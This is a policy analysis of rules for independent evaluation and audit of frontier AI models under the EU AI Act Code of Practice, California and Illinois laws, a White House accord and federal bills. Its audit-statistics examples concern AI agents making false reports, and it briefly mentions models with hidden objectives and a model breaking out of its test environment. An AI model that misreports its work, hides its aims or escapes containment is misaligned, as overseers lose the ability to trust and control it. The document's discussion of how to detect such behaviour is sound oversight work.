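The EU's AI Act places legal duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. A company can decline to sign the Code, but it must then comply with the Act another way. The chapter's chairs assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

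Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the access evaluators should receive, including chains of thought, data on the model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. Many evaluators have had less access than this through an API.

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. This is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it means a model can lawfully go without any outside test.

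The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, says this judgement depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. But models with the same score on one test can behave very differently on another, as Anthropic's models did.

Signatories must do a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, but the lighter tests they run during training don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3. An outside evaluator might therefore see a model only after staff have used it internally for months.

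The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the Code. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

### California

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any third-party evaluations, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks. The law firm Akerman noted that neither state had a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks.

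Two laws signed in September 2026 prepare for audits without requiring any. SB 813 tells a state agency to develop criteria for designating *independent verification organisations*, auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire one. Developers still have some reason to buy an audit, because one that followed the state's standards will count as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system.

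AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before selling or conducting an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes independence rules that bar auditors from, for example, reviewing systems they helped build or negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. Auditors must also report gaps in the evidence or access they received. The Illinois Act requires a description of what the auditor reviewed but doesn't expressly require a list of what was missing.

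### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Neither that account nor IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* mentions a deadline, a minimum level of access or a duty to publish the findings. A company could probably keep the promise with a narrow, confidential review. The text raises the possibility of making these steps law later.

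The US government also tests models itself by agreement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that agreements announced in May let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before and after release.

### Federal bills

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require yearly audits of whether large developers follow their frameworks. Very large developers would also have to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, gives the threshold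 for very large developers as revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

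The bill might also prevent the Illinois audit requirement from taking effect. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor, said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Even without that provision, the Illinois Act lets developers comply by meeting a federal standard with equivalent audits.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Without a licence requirement, new evaluators could start work sooner, but the government would have no licence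 to revoke when an evaluator does poor work.

### Following a framework and having a safe model

The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois Act as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended. But an auditor can confirm that a company followed its processes without learning much about whether its model is safe.

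Suppose two developers voluntarily extend their safety frameworks to cover false reports by their agents. The first promises to run 300 tasks before each release and have a manager review the results. Its agent makes 4 false reports, a rate of about 13 per 1,000, and the manager reads the results and releases it anyway. The auditor finds full compliance. The second developer promises 3,000 tasks but runs only 2,800 because a server fails. It has broken its promise, even though its agent made no false reports and its customers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1.1 per 1,000.

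Customers may therefore learn very little about a model's safety from a clean compliance audit. If 95% of developers with safe models and 85% of those with unsafe models follow their frameworks, a clean audit should raise a customer's estimate that a model is safe from 50% to only 53%. The outside test in the earlier example raised it to 91%.

Compliance audits reveal more when the framework contains a measurable commitment. If a developer promises not to release its agent unless a named evaluator finds at most 12 false reports in 19,400 tasks, an auditor who confirms compliance also confirms that the agent passed a demanding test. Illinois doesn't require such commitments. A framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds and uses third parties, but the developer chooses the thresholds. Because the Act penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, lawyers may advise them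 to promise as little as possible.

Legislators still have a good reason to require audits of procedures, because an auditor can prove that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. Nobody can estimate the chance of a billion-dollar accident by counting failures in 3,000 tasks.

The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to judge whether the largest developers' frameworks, if followed as written, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. A verifier could reject a framework that relied on too few tests or let managers ignore the results. The EU Code comes closest to requiring a measurement of the model itself, but each signatory writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a developer could still decide that the risk was acceptable after an evaluator found a dangerous capability.

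### How a mandate changes cost and quality

If a law requires more developers to use the same test, the cost of designing that test is spread across more companies. Ten developers can use the same virology questions, but an auditor has to read each company's framework and records separately. Sharing would therefore save more under a law that requires model testing than under one that requires compliance audits.

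Laws can also reduce how much developers and evaluators have to negotiate. The Illinois Act settles several points they have argued over in private contracts, including access to unredacted documents and the permitted reasons for redaction. SB 813 requires California's agency to let one audit satisfy several similar requirements where practicable.

The demand for evaluators would rise, however, and the timing of audits would matter as much as their number. If ten developers each needed a team of six for three months a year, 15 full-time evaluators could do the work as long as the audits were spread evenly over the year. If every developer waited until the last quarter, the work would require 60 evaluators. Regulators could avoid much of this increase by giving companies different deadlines.

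Registration fees can discourage small evaluators. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If fees had to cover the lower figure and only 20 auditors registered, each would pay $250,000 a year. The actual fee may be far lower because the registry will include auditors of many kinds of AI system.

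AB 1405 also lets licensed accountants meet several of its requirements through their existing professional standards. Accounting firms could relieve the shortage for compliance work, but checking records requires different skills from testing a model for hidden objectives.

A mandate guarantees that developers will buy a report, but they may choose the least demanding one that satisfies the law. Suppose a compliance audit costs $300,000 and a voluntary study of the model costs $2 million. A company with a fixed budget for outside work might pay for the audit and cut back the study. The best evaluators could also end up checking paperwork.

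Regulators can discourage this only if they have the staff to tell a good report from a poor one. The chairs of the EU chapter recommended expanding the European AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. In Illinois, the Act gives the attorney general only a redacted copy of the audit report, and it doesn't provide for anyone to repeat part of the auditor's work.

### Arguments for and against mandates

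State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued that powerful AI systems threaten humanity and that California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported both California laws as a durable framework for safety and accountability. MLex (2026) reports that policymakers are increasingly reluctant to let companies assess themselves when the companies' own agents can behave in ways they don't expect.

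Some large developers favour audits too. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both the big developers and safety advocates supported third-party auditing. OpenAI has endorsed the similar state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A careful developer gains if its rivals have to bear the same costs, but established companies can afford those costs more easily than newcomers can.

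Amuse on X worries that a few licensed verifiers with long waiting lists could keep new companies out of the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the largest developers would need a licensed verifier, and the Government Accountability Office would study the verification market's capacity every year. This reduces the risk for start-ups, though a growing company could still face a long wait once it became large enough to need a verifier.

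The California Chamber of Commerce has called AB 1405 premature because auditing standards are lacking, according to *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), Citizen Portal's automated summary of the hearing. This is a strong objection to requiring developers to prove that a model has no hidden aims, because no current test can show this reliably. It is a much weaker objection to compliance audits, because an auditor needs no new science to check whether a company ran the tests it promised.

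The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly argues that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's own blueprint for a federal law depend on unstated prerequisites. For example, an auditor can't judge whether a company passed a severe-risk test until someone has defined the test and the passing score. In Virginia, a new law directs officials to first assess whether independent verification is feasible (DLA Piper, 2026).

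Representative Josh Gottheimer has said that third-party audits alone aren't sufficient, and he wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. Such reviews would need many of the same scarce experts that audits do.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the independent verification model, prefers competing private verifiers because they can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite a law. The government would revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice. Catastrophes are too rare to be the only test of that work. If a careless verifier had ten clients and each had a 1% chance of a catastrophe in any year, regulators would wait about ten years on average for the first one. They would identify careless verifiers much sooner by checking whether verifiers had missed the causes of smaller incidents, such as a model breaking out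 of its test environment.
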